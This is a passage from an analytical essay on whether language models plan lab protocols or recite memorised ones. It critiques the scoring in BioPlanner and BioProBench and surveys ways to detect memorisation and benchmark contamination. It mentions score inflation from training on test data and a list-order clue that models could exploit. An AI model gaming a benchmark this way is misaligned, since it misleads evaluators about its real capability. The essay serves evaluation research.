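Both halves of the criterion are necessary. A model that always recites the same protocol will pass every test with an irrelevant change and fail every test with a relevant one. If there are equal numbers of each and the testers report only the average, this model scores 50% without any planning. A model that rewrites the protocol whenever the request looks different will fail the tests with irrelevant changes. The changes a model makes also have to be correct, since shortening the 72 °C step for a longer target is worse than leaving it alone.

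*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average performance is well above a baseline and survives minor changes in the task's wording. This definition covers only whether the model stays consistent when it should, so a model that recites the PCR protocol however the request is phrased would satisfy it.

The other half resembles the philosopher James Woodward's idea that someone who understands a system can answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It describes two hypothetical programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance as *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time, ignoring air resistance. In one test, LOOK-UP gets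 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the measurements include the effect of air resistance. But only EQUATION can give an answer for a time missing from the table.

Chen and colleagues also ask whether such tests depend on someone deciding in advance which features are relevant. This can be hard in laboratory work, because doubling the amount of plasmid makes no difference to the PCR, but using a thousand times as much might stop it from working. Specialists therefore have to decide which changes matter before the test, and they may have to run the experiment when they are unsure.

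### Hard cases for the criterion

Experts also work from memory. A biologist who has run the same PCR for years types in the programme without thinking about the speed of Taq. She still meets the criterion for planning if she would change the programme for a longer target, because the criterion concerns what she would do if the facts were different. She doesn't have to work out every familiar step again. A good model shouldn't avoid recall either, because a procedure that many laboratories have tested is usually safer than one invented on the spot.

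For the same reason, one failure doesn't show that a model cannot plan. It may reproduce the usual programme because it didn't account for the new length, yet answer correctly when prompted to check each step. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which better prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which require further training.

Some standard procedures have only one sensible form. For example, many laboratories prepare plasmids with a commercial kit whose solutions work only in a fixed order. A planner and a reciter would both follow the manual, so a correct answer doesn't distinguish them. The test writer can apply the criterion only by changing something that matters, such as making one of the solutions unavailable. If the test writer can't find such a change, the question measures knowledge of the procedure and should not count towards a planning score.

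A model that has memorised the rule for adapting a protocol, as well as the protocol itself, is harder to judge. If it allows 3 minutes for 3,000 base pairs, it may have recalled Taq's speed from a manual and multiplied. But most biologists learned the rule the same way, and it would be odd to hold the model to a higher standard. Its answer depends on the length for the right reason, so it meets the criterion in this respect.

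A model can handle a single change to a protocol by recalling a rule, but recalled rules may not be enough when they conflict. Suppose that a PCR target is 3,000 base pairs long and the machine is free for only an hour. One rule gives an extension time of 3 minutes at 72 °C, which makes each cycle 4 minutes long. Another is to cut the number of cycles to 20, but that would still take 80 minutes. The model has to notice the conflict and find another solution, such as a faster enzyme. Success on several such conflicts is much better evidence of planning than success on the same number of single changes.

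### Block's lookup table

A machine could fully satisfy the criterion without doing anything like planning. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a machine for conversation. Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

Block starts from the enormous but finite set of conversations that people could type in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out those in which at least one party's contributions are sensible and records them on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

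The machine would reply sensibly to anything the interrogator typed. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and so appears to play brilliantly without giving any evidence that he is good at chess.

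A machine of this kind for protocols would store a suitable answer to every possible request, including the 3-minute step for 3,000 base pairs and the 20-cycle programme for the one-hour limit. Its output would change or stay the same in the same cases as a planner's, although it chose none of the steps itself. The criterion can therefore provide evidence of planning but can't define it.

Block considers the objection that nobody could build the machine. He estimates that an hour's conversation allows some 10^1500 strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. Testers have a practical question, so the size of the table matters to them. If a request can vary in 20 independent ways with five options each, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion,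 different requests. At 641 tokens per protocol, the average that O'Donoghue and colleagues measured, the table would contain about 60 quadrillion tokens, thousands of times more text than developers use to train large models.

Block's suggestion for a smaller machine is more worrying for testers. He writes that a machine might need relatively few stored conversations and a bag of simple tricks if it only had to do as well as most people. Similarly, a model with many memorised protocols and a few rules of thumb could pass a test that changes one familiar fact at a time, but it would struggle if the test changed several facts in unfamiliar combinations.

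Others reject Block's verdict on the full-sized machine. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the table could be an "optimized" version of an intelligent program, produced by software that automatically rewrote the original. Anyone who credits the original program with mental states should then credit the table with them too. By the same reasoning, if someone built the protocol table by running a good planner on every request, the planning would have happened in advance.

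Millière and Buckner suggest treating the idea that a language model is only a lookup table as a null hypothesis, which researchers then try to refute with evidence. They think language models are more than this because the models can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs. In a protocol test, the null hypothesis would be that the model recalled its answer, and a tester would reject it once the model had handled changes that recall could not plausibly cover.

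### Whether only behaviour matters for risk

Someone worried about dangerous uses could object that this difference doesn't matter, since a working protocol is just as useful if the model recited it. The same literature offers support for this objection. Chen and colleagues write that performance may matter most for AI systems that serve as tools, and Chollet accepts performance as the right measure when the task itself is the end goal. Harding and Sharadin add that people may be able to do something with a model's help that the model can't do alone. A user who can spot and fix small mistakes may need only a recited protocol.

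The objection is right about any answer that testers have already seen. But risk assessors also have to predict behaviour they haven't seen, especially when they use harmless protocols as stand-ins for hazardous ones. LOOK-UP and EQUATION can give the same prediction for every time in the table. Even someone who cares only about the predictions needs to know which program is running before relying on it for a time outside the table.

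Block's machine would match a planner's behaviour on every request, so it would be exactly as dangerous, whether or not it counts as intelligent. An actual model that depends on recall, however, would become less reliable on requests unlike anything in its training text.

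## Scoring a plan by its likeness to a published protocol

A written protocol is hard to grade because many different protocols would work. The quickest solution is to score the model's answer by how closely it matches the published protocol behind the question (the reference). This gives full marks to a model that recites the reference and fewer to one that plans an equally good procedure of its own.

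BLEU, a measure from machine translation, shows how badly this can go. It is based on the share of the answer's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Multiplying the four shares and taking the fourth root gives the score, on a scale of 0 to 100, with a deduction if the answer is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference for one step of the PCR is "Extend at 72 °C for 60 seconds", and two models answer as follows:

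| Answer | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extend at 72 °C for 5 seconds" | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 64 |
| "Let Taq copy the strands for one minute at 72 °C" | 4/11 | 2/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

The first answer would ruin the experiment, while the second is correct. BLEU rarely falls to zero over a whole protocol, because some four-word sequence usually matches, but it is still biased towards the reference's wording.

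### BioPlanner's permitted functions

O'Donoghue and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2023 with BioPlanner, the first automatic test of protocol writing in biology. They borrowed an idea from robotics, where a planner chooses from a fixed list of actions. If every answer uses only actions from the same list, differences in wording disappear.

They first removed protocols that a text-only model could not read properly, such as those with tables, and protocols with fewer than three steps. For each of the 100 that remained, GPT-4 defined a set of functions, such as "mix solution" or "spin tube", and rewrote the steps as a sequence of calls to them. The protocols averaged 10.3 functions and 17.2 lines of pseudocode each. A program returned faulty code to GPT-4 for correction, for example when a number had no unit. A laboratory scientist then checked each result line by line against the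 original. Of these, 59 needed no changes and 24 needed changes to at most three lines. The dataset is called BIOPROT.

The model under test had to write the pseudocode without seeing the original steps. O'Donoghue and colleagues measured how far its sequence of calls was from the reference with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing by the number of calls in the reference, *N*, gives the normalised edit distance:

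normalised edit distance = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / *N*

A perfect match scores 0, and higher scores are worse. The paper's appendix includes a protocol for ethanol precipitation, a routine way to concentrate DNA. The reference has eight calls: add salt, add ethanol, mix, freeze, spin, remove the liquid, dry the DNA pellet and dissolve it in fresh liquid. The model's version has the same eight in the same order, plus four more after the liquid is removed: add ethanol, mix, spin and remove the liquid again. Four insertions turn the reference into the model's version, so the distance is four divided by the reference's eight calls, or 0.5.

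The four extra calls form a wash, which many laboratories include to remove leftover salt, so a biologist might prefer the model's version. (The wash should use diluted ethanol, but the permitted function had no separate setting for its concentration.) If another model reproduced the reference but left out the step that spins the tube, the DNA would stay suspended in the liquid, and the next step would discard most of it. This plan would still score better than the one with the wash. It is one deletion from the reference, so its distance is 1/8 = 0.125, a quarter of the other plan's distance.

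The model's version also has a real mistake that doesn't affect the edit distance, which compares only function names. The reference adds a tenth of a volume of 3 M sodium acetate, which brings the solution to about 0.27 M. The model adds the same volume of 0.3 M sodium acetate, apparently confusing the stock concentration with the final one, which leaves the salt ten times too dilute. O'Donoghue and colleagues scored the values separately, partly by using a language model to measure their similarity in meaning, but this score hardly varied. It was 82 to 83 out of 100 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 80 for Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

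Short answers can also do surprisingly well on this measure, where lower scores are better. A blank page scores 1, because restoring the reference takes *N* insertions. In one setting, Llama 2 7B used only 30% of the reference's function calls and scored 0.56, while GPT-4 used 87% and scored 0.685.

As a check, O'Donoghue and colleagues showed GPT-4 the reference protocol and a model's plan and asked which fitted the description better. GPT-4 chose the model's plan in 36% to 44% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. Many plans that were very unlike the reference may therefore have been about as good. But they acknowledge that GPT-4 may have been a poor judge.

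### A clue in the order of the list

The list of permitted functions also gave away part of the answer. GPT-4 had usually defined the functions in the order in which the protocol used them, and the prompt kept that order. O'Donoghue and colleagues noticed this and ran the tests again with the list shuffled. In one test the model had to pick the next step of a partly written protocol, and in the other it wrote the whole protocol:

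| | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, next-step accuracy | 65% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4, next-step accuracy | 70.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-3.5, edit distance for a whole protocol | 0.498 | 0.945 |
| GPT-4, edit distance for a whole protocol | 0.396 | 0.722 |

The ethanol precipitation shows how strong the clue could be. Its eight functions are listed in the same order as its eight steps, so a program that called each function once, from top to bottom, would score a perfect 0 without any knowledge of DNA. This would not always work perfectly, because most protocols use some functions more than once. But without the clue, GPT-3.5 still chose mostly the right functions, yet its average distance was barely better than that of a blank page.

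This fault is separate from memorisation, because a model could exploit the order of the list without ever having seen the protocol. Shuffling the list removes that clue but does not stop a model from recalling memorised text, so GPT-4's 57.0% may still include a good deal of recall. GPT-4's score fell less than GPT-3.5's, which could mean that it understood the procedures better or that it remembered their usual order better.

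An undergraduate in biomedical sciences, with web access and no time limit, got 54.8% right on 32 of the shuffled next-step questions. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the comparison is rough. But with unlimited time, the student would probably have done better if each question had only one sensible answer.

Even a shuffled list contains most of the plan, since an entry such as "dry pellet" shows that the procedure has a pellet to dry. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the choice of steps separately by mixing a protocol's functions with those of other protocols. When the other protocols were chosen at random, 48.8% of the functions GPT-4 picked were correct, against 87.5% for the student. GPT-4's score was low partly because of the scoring, which counted "Mix" from another protocol as wrong where the reference had "MixSubstance".

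### A test at the bench

The study's most direct evidence came from running a protocol. O'Donoghue and colleagues asked for a way to grow a single colony of *E. coli* overnight and then store the culture in glycerol, which protects the cells in the freezer. GPT-4 searched the dataset and found two protocols, "Overnight Bacterial Batch Culture" and "Glycerol Stock". Given eight functions from them, it wrote a new protocol: grow the colony in 5 mL of broth with ampicillin at 37 °C, mix 0.5 mL of the culture with 0.5 mL of 50% glycerol, and store the tube at −80 °C. A scientist followed these instructions, thawed the cells after an hour and spread them on a plate, where they grew.

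The protocol worked, but it's weak evidence of planning. It was new only in that no single entry in BIOPROT contained it. The dataset contained each half, and the request listed both in the right order, so GPT-4 only had to decide that the finished culture goes into the glycerol. The combined procedure is among the most common in microbiology, and guides to making glycerol stocks often start with an overnight culture, so the combination was probably in GPT-4's training data.

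GPT-4 also added ampicillin to the broth. This antibiotic kills ordinary *E. coli*, so it belongs there only if the bacteria carry a gene for resistance, which the request did not mention. GPT-4 had a function for adding an antibiotic, presumably because one of the retrieved protocols used one. The culture grew, so the strain was presumably resistant, but a planner would have asked about resistance or left the ampicillin out.

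The result is also weak evidence about storage, because some *E. coli* survive an hour in the freezer without glycerol, and the only control was a plate with no bacteria, which showed that the agar was clean. GPT-4 wrote a second protocol, for growing *Symbiodinium*, an alga that lives in corals, and extracting its DNA. This task is much less routine and would have been a better test. A scientist judged the protocol accurate, but the laboratory had no *Symbiodinium* to try it on.

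### BioProBench's generation task

Liu and colleagues returned to ordinary text in 2025 with BioProBench. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write its generation questions by extracting key information from a published protocol and basing tasks on it, with answers taken strictly from the original. A protocol could supply up to nine tasks, from easy ones with simple steps to a difficult one with several levels of sub-steps.

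It is not entirely clear how much the prompt helps the model. Liu and colleagues describe the task as assembling given content, "not de novo creation", but the sample prompt they publish includes none of the original steps. The scores suggest that the models were not given the steps, since a model that had them could copy them and match nearly all of the reference.

Besides BLEU, they introduced two measures that work on whole steps. These compare steps by meaning, using lists of numbers like those that Sun and colleagues made from protocol titles. Two steps match if the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, is at least 0.7. Then:

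step recall = reference steps with a match in the model's protocol / all reference steps

step precision = the model's steps with a match in the reference / all the model's steps

A model's plan can lose points against the five-step PCR protocol without leaving anything out. For example, a model might merge the three heating steps into one, keep the mixing and the gel, and add a control tube without DNA, for four steps in all. The merged step might match the 30 cycles but be too unlike the short steps before and after them to match those as well. Three of the five reference steps then have a match, so recall is 60%. Precision is 75% because the control, though good practice, has no counterpart in the reference.

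Neither formula accounts for the order of steps. A model that listed the reference steps in reverse, with the gel first and the mixing last, would score 100% on both. A step with 5 seconds at 72 °C instead of 1 minute would probably still count as a match, since changing a single number barely alters the overall meaning. Liu and colleagues test ordering and error-finding in separate tasks, so the benchmark as a whole does not ignore these faults.

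They tested 13 models. The table compares five of them, with accuracy on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions in the first column:

| Model | Multiple choice | Step recall | Step precision | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 37.0% | 21.0% | 7.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.3% | 37.2% | 26.9% | 10.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9% | 42.8% | 22.6% | 8.38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.9% | 35.9% | 31.7% | 9.26 |
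| BioMedGPT-10B | 20.2% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 6.84 |

The highest BLEU score of any model was 10.23, and the highest step recall was 42.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that models left out or garbled more than half of the essential steps. Step recall can't support a claim that strong, because an unmatched step may have been merged, split or replaced by something equally good, and not every published step is essential.

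The ranking of the models is another reason to doubt these scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both the multiple-choice and the step-ordering tasks. BioMedGPT-10B, a small biomedical model, did no better than chance on the five-option multiple-choice questions, largely because it often failed to give a usable answer. Yet the two models score almost the same on BLEU and step precision. Step recall separates them much better, so it does seem to measure some aspect of a protocol's quality.

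Asking the models to reason first mostly lowered their scores. When the prompt had them set out the objective, preconditions and phases of the experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's step recall fell from 42.8% to 39.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's BLEU from 7.11 to 4.79. Liu and colleagues think that the extra structure disrupted the writing. Thinking about the goal may also have moved the models further from the published wording, which would lower their scores even if the protocols were no worse.

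The team has since tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The BioProBench page on Hugging Face gives no scores for them, but reports that even the most advanced models omit necessary steps. If this claim is based on low step recall, the same doubt applies, and it grows as models improve, because a stronger model has more ways to write a good protocol that differs from the reference.

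### Low overlap and memorisation

A mean BLEU score of 10 shows that the models seldom reproduced the reference protocols word for word, because an exact copy would score close to 100. It doesn't rule out that they had memorised some of the protocols. If a model reproduced 5% of the references perfectly and averaged 5.3 on the rest, its mean score would still be about 10.

Low overlap also doesn't rule out recall. A model may paraphrase a protocol from its training data or reproduce a different version of the same procedure. It may reproduce the times and temperatures, which make up few of the words, in new sentences. It may even have memorised the exact text but not produce it, because the prompt describes the protocol in general terms and doesn't quote the opening lines. A high score wouldn't prove memorisation either, because two people who use the same plasmid kit may independently write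 nearly the same protocol.

Because the scores are low, word-for-word recitation cannot have inflated them by much. But developers still have an incentive to train on the source protocols, since doing so could raise a model's score without making it a better planner. This is also easy to do by accident because of how the team released the data. In March 2026 it released separate training and test files for each task, but the BioProBench page offers the raw protocols beside them. A developer who left out the test file could still train on the text of the reference answers. In July the team reduced the collection to 22,413 protocols to meet licensing terms, which does not affect copies already downloaded.

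### Retrieval from the benchmark's own collection

Liu and colleagues also gave the generation task to ProAgent, their agent that looks up passages before it answers. Its step recall was 62.24%, compared with the best score without retrieval of 42.8%. The BioPro project page lists a BLEU score of 16.37 for ProAgent and 10.23 for the best model without retrieval. In the benchmark's 2026 conference version, they present ProAgent as evidence of their collection's value.

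As with the multiple-choice questions, the source protocols may have been in the collection that the agent searched, since Liu and colleagues do not mention removing them. If so, the agent could find the text that its answer would be compared with, and at least part of the gain would come from search-time contamination.

The agent did not copy the source every time, or both its scores would be much higher. It may often have found related protocols instead, retrieved only fragments, or rewritten what it found. Using related protocols is legitimate, because a biologist would consult them too. A second run without the test protocols and their near copies would show how much of the gain came from finding the answers. If step recall stayed near 62%, the collection would be as useful as the team believes. If it fell back towards 43%, most of the gain would have come from the answers.

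### Attempts to loosen the comparison

Sun and colleagues complain that most existing tests only require a model to restate the original protocol, and that references written in ordinary language make scoring harder. For their own test, they processed 400 protocols separately from their training data. In the harder tasks, they added one to four irrelevant actions so that a model could not simply use every action provided, as it could in BioPlanner's main task. But they still scored answers by their similarity to a reference, including its number of steps.

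A checklist allows more variation. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), which describes an AI system for designing and adapting biological experiments, used one to give 376 protocols scores out of 100, and experts confirmed the final scores. Up to 30 points depend on whether the protocol covers the functions the checklist requires. Related additions lose no points, so the wash in the ethanol precipitation would not lower the score. But the checklist comes from the source documents, and another 10 points depend on how many of their parameters the answer keeps. A recited protocol would therefore score very well, and changing a published temperature to a better one could lose points. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) scores answers with a rubric written for a task that changes or extends the published protocol.

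Running a plan in the laboratory tests it without comparing it to a published protocol. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* that automated laboratory work needs "more than plausible protocol text", because the plan must also fit the equipment and respond to experimental results. A laboratory run would expose the salt that was ten times too dilute and would not penalise the harmless wash. But laboratory runs are slow and expensive, and a working protocol would pass whether it was recited or planned.

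## Testing whether a model has memorised a protocol's text

Testers trying to tell whether a model recited a protocol or planned it can check for memorised text. If the developer has published the training data, testers can search it for the protocol. Otherwise, they have to use the model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to each token, to infer whether the protocol was in the training data.

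A model may have trained on a protocol once without memorising any of its wording, or it may know the protocol's contents from near copies without having trained on the original.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check requires the training data but not the model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, are the only open models with complete access to every stage of training.

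The tester breaks the protocol into overlapping runs of, say, 13 tokens and looks up each run in the data:

overlap = runs that occur in the training data / all runs in the protocol

A protocol of 641 tokens, the average length in BioPlanner's sample, has 641 − 13 + 1 = 629 runs of 13 consecutive tokens. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that takes under 20 milliseconds on average to count how often a run occurs in 1.4 trillion tokens of text.

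Deciding how much overlap is too much is harder. Suppose that 480 of the 629 runs (76%) occur in the data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues treat a text as unseen only if the overlap is below 20%, but an older test collection called MIMIR allowed up to 80%, so the protocol would count as unseen only under MIMIR's rule. Overlap can also be high when the data contain no copy of the protocol. The line "30 cycles of 95 °C for 30 seconds, 55 °C for 30 seconds" is longer than 13 tokens and appears on many web pages, so even an unpublished protocol would match in places. A single document that contains most of the runs, including the unusual ones, is much better evidence that the data include a copy.

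Finding a document with the protocol's text in the training data shows that the model was exposed to it, but the model may still have forgotten it. If the search finds nothing, this wording was not in the data, but a reworded version may have been. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that reworded test questions were widespread in Olmo 3's training data, despite its developers' strong efforts to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such rewordings raised scores on the reasoning test MuSR by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a control test stayed flat.

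Testers can also start from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that highlights passages of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, that data contains 4.6 trillion tokens. In a protocol test, the tool could trace an unusual incubation time to the page it came from.

### Asking the model to finish the protocol

When the training data are secret, testers often use a completion test. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable if the model produces it exactly when given the text that came before it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. They usually asked for 50 tokens.

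For a protocol, the tester supplies the first half and compares the model's continuation with the real second half. An exact match is a strict requirement, since one changed word breaks it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, also accept a close match, where

edit distance / length of the longer text ≤ 1 − *r*

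With *r* = 0.9, up to a tenth of the tokens may differ.

A model can also produce a good continuation from general knowledge. Given the mixing step of the PCR protocol, it can easily guess that heating, 30 cycles and a gel will follow, so the test needs a control. Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different data, and it completed about 6% of them. A GPT-Neo model of similar size, which had trained on the passages, completed 40%. GPT-2 mostly succeeded on number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

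Testers seldom have a second model that differs only in not having been trained on the published protocols, but they can give the same model unpublished protocols of the same kind. Suppose its output closely matches the second half of 14 out of 40 published plasmid preparations and 2 out of 40 unpublished ones. About 12 of the 14 matches are then probably due to recall, assuming the two sets are equally conventional. If the unpublished protocols come from a laboratory with unusual habits, they are harder to guess, and the comparison overestimates recall.

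### Details that nobody could work out

The test becomes sharper if it counts only arbitrary details. Suppose a published PCR protocol says to mix for 7 seconds, spin the tube for 12 seconds, let the gel set for 35 minutes, run it at 115 volts and photograph it with an exposure of 0.8 seconds. Nearby values would work just as well, so a planner has no reason to choose exactly these. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing each value, and the guesses are independent, the probability of matching at least four of the five by chance is

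5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. Four matches would be strong evidence that the model had met this protocol or a close copy.

This result depends heavily on the assumed 5% chance of guessing each value. If the values were round numbers that many laboratories use, that chance might be 20%, and the probability of at least four matches would rise to 0.0067, or about 1 in 150. A tester who checked 100 such protocols would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm. The guesses may not be independent either, because a model that takes one value from a supplier's manual may take the others from it too. Testers can estimate the chance of a lucky guess by asking the model for the same details of unpublished protocols.

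Even a long exact match doesn't prove that the protocol itself was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and collected passages the models could complete. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and retrained the models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. When the team also deleted partial matches, the models completed only about 1%. Some of the surviving completions came from near copies, some from shorter overlapping fragments and some from predictable patterns such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with an OLMo model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

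In a protocol test, which copy a model learned from matters less than it may in a copyright dispute, because a model that recites a near copy is still reciting. The only false alarms are passages that are predictable without memorisation, and the control is meant to catch those.

A failed completion test is weaker evidence than a successful one. The largest model that Carlini and colleagues tested completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of preceding text, and 65% when given 450. A tester who supplies only a title and the first step may therefore miss text that the model would recite after reading half the protocol. The result also depends on how the tester counts matches. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found up to twice as many cases of possible memorisation when it also counted approximate matches and matches in meaning.

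### How repetition affects memorisation

Some models can recite very long texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had apparently memorised most of several books, while most models had memorised little of some other books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter book, almost word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model. People quote and copy these novels far more than any laboratory protocol.

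In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of copies in the training data and of the prompt's length. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the test passages. Models did complete some passages that had appeared only a few times, but this was rare.

A weakness of such findings is that texts with many copies may also be easier to learn. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, removed this problem by choosing at random which texts to insert into the training data and how often, from zero to 256 times. Repetition caused memorisation, but the same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens of training data than in 100 billion. Timing also made a large difference. The finished model had not memorised the texts when the copies appeared only in the first quarter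 of training, and it had memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

*An Annotated Corpus for Machine Reading of Instructions in Wet Lab Protocols* (2018) notes that research groups adapt each protocol from a canonical source. The useful details, such as the order of the steps and the temperatures, therefore recur many times in different words, while an arbitrary detail such as 7 seconds of mixing may appear only once. This makes memorisation hard to test for, because a model is less likely to remember the arbitrary values, which would show that it had seen the text, than the values it could have worked out anyway.

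### Prompting with and without the source's name

A model may reproduce a text exactly only when the prompt names its source. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) used this to test for leaked datasets. They gave a model the beginning of an item and asked it to finish the item exactly, once with the dataset's name in the prompt and once without. One item, from a set of sentence pairs called WNLI, began with a dog chasing a cat up a tree. When the prompt included the dataset's name, GPT-4 produced the exact second sentence, "The cat waited at the top," but without the name it wrote a different sentence with a similar meaning.

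They did this for ten items from each part of a dataset and used two rules to decide whether the dataset had leaked. Under the first, it counted as leaked if naming it made the completions significantly closer to the originals. Under the second, GPT-4 compared the completions with the originals, and one exact match or two near-exact matches were enough. The second rule agreed with human experts in 92% to 100% of cases, but the experts had no access to the training data, so this mainly shows that GPT-4 could recognise a match. The method also detected all three datasets on which the team had deliberately trained GPT-3.5, which is better evidence that it works.

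Shi, Xiang and colleagues tried the method on OLMo 2 models, whose training data they knew, and it did no better than guessing. They judged single texts instead of groups of ten, and their largest model had 32 billion parameters. The method may therefore still work for bigger models and much-copied datasets, but a negative result from it means very little.

The tester could first ask the model to continue "this protocol", and then to continue the protocol with a given title and authors on protocols.io. If only the second request produces the 115 volts, naming the protocol has helped the model recall a particular text. A third request with the wrong authors would be a useful control, because any mention of a laboratory might make the model write in more detail.

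Testers can also question the model directly. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) uses a prompt that asks whether a model recognises a named paper, what the paper found, and the exact test statistic and sample size, and allows "unknown" as an answer. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) applies a similar check to laboratory tasks. For each task, it records whether Claude Opus 5.5, with all tools disabled, recognises the source study and recalls its conclusion, and whether the study appeared before or after the model's knowledge cutoff. A model's claim to recognise a protocol is poor evidence because models can be wrong about their own training. Exact values are more useful because testers can check them.

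### Membership inference from token probabilities

A model may not recite a text but still find it less surprising than it would if the text were new. Membership inference uses this to estimate whether a text was in the training data. The best-known method is Min-K%, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. Its premise is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that the model considers very unlikely, and a familiar text contains fewer. The tester obtains the probability of each token given the ones before it, selects the *k*% with the lowest probabilities, and averages their logarithms:

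Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

The sum covers only the selected tokens, and *E* is how many there are. The team found that *k* = 20 worked best. In a ten-token line from a protocol, this selects the two least probable tokens, which might be the "7" in "7 seconds" and the "115" in "115 volts". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the score is (ln 0.02 + ln 0.01) / 2 = −4.3. If it has seen the line and gives them 0.3 and 0.2, the score is −1.4. A score closer to zero suggests that the model has seen the text, but to set the threshold the tester needs texts already known to be in or out of the training data.

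Researchers usually rate these methods by their AUC, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72 on Wikipedia articles about events, where the seen articles dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 onwards.

Old and new articles also differ in subject and vocabulary, so a method can separate them without detecting memorisation. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that "blind" methods, which never consult the model, can do far better than published ones on the same test collections. Shi, Xiang and colleagues corrected for this by matching seen and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best of 15 methods that needed no labelled examples then reached an AUC of 0.68, and Min-K% reached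 0.66. On academic papers, the most protocol-like texts in the collection, the better methods averaged 0.50. Without the matching, some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42.

The main reason why single texts are hard to detect is probably that they leave so little trace. Wei and colleagues applied Min-K% to their largest model, which had 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training data, and obtained these AUCs:

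| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A protocol that appears in only one or two places is therefore almost undetectable by this method. A kit manual that hundreds of websites have copied word for word might be easy to detect, although the largest models train on far more text, so each copy makes up a smaller share of their training data.

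Some methods pool weak signals from many texts to judge whether a model was trained on a whole dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. One of the three, LLM Dataset Inference, was right in 28 of 32 cases on small samples from a known training set. It compares the suspect texts with unseen texts of exactly the same kind, and it gave false alarms when the two kinds differed. Zarzecki and colleagues used more than 1,000 texts in each set. ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, and anyone who could collect 1,000 unpublished protocols would do better to build a test from them.

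Later training can weaken the signal further. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests ten detection methods on models that had trained on test questions, and reports that subsequent reinforcement learning conceals the contamination. Developers now use reinforcement learning on almost all leading models.

### The question-order test for leaked datasets

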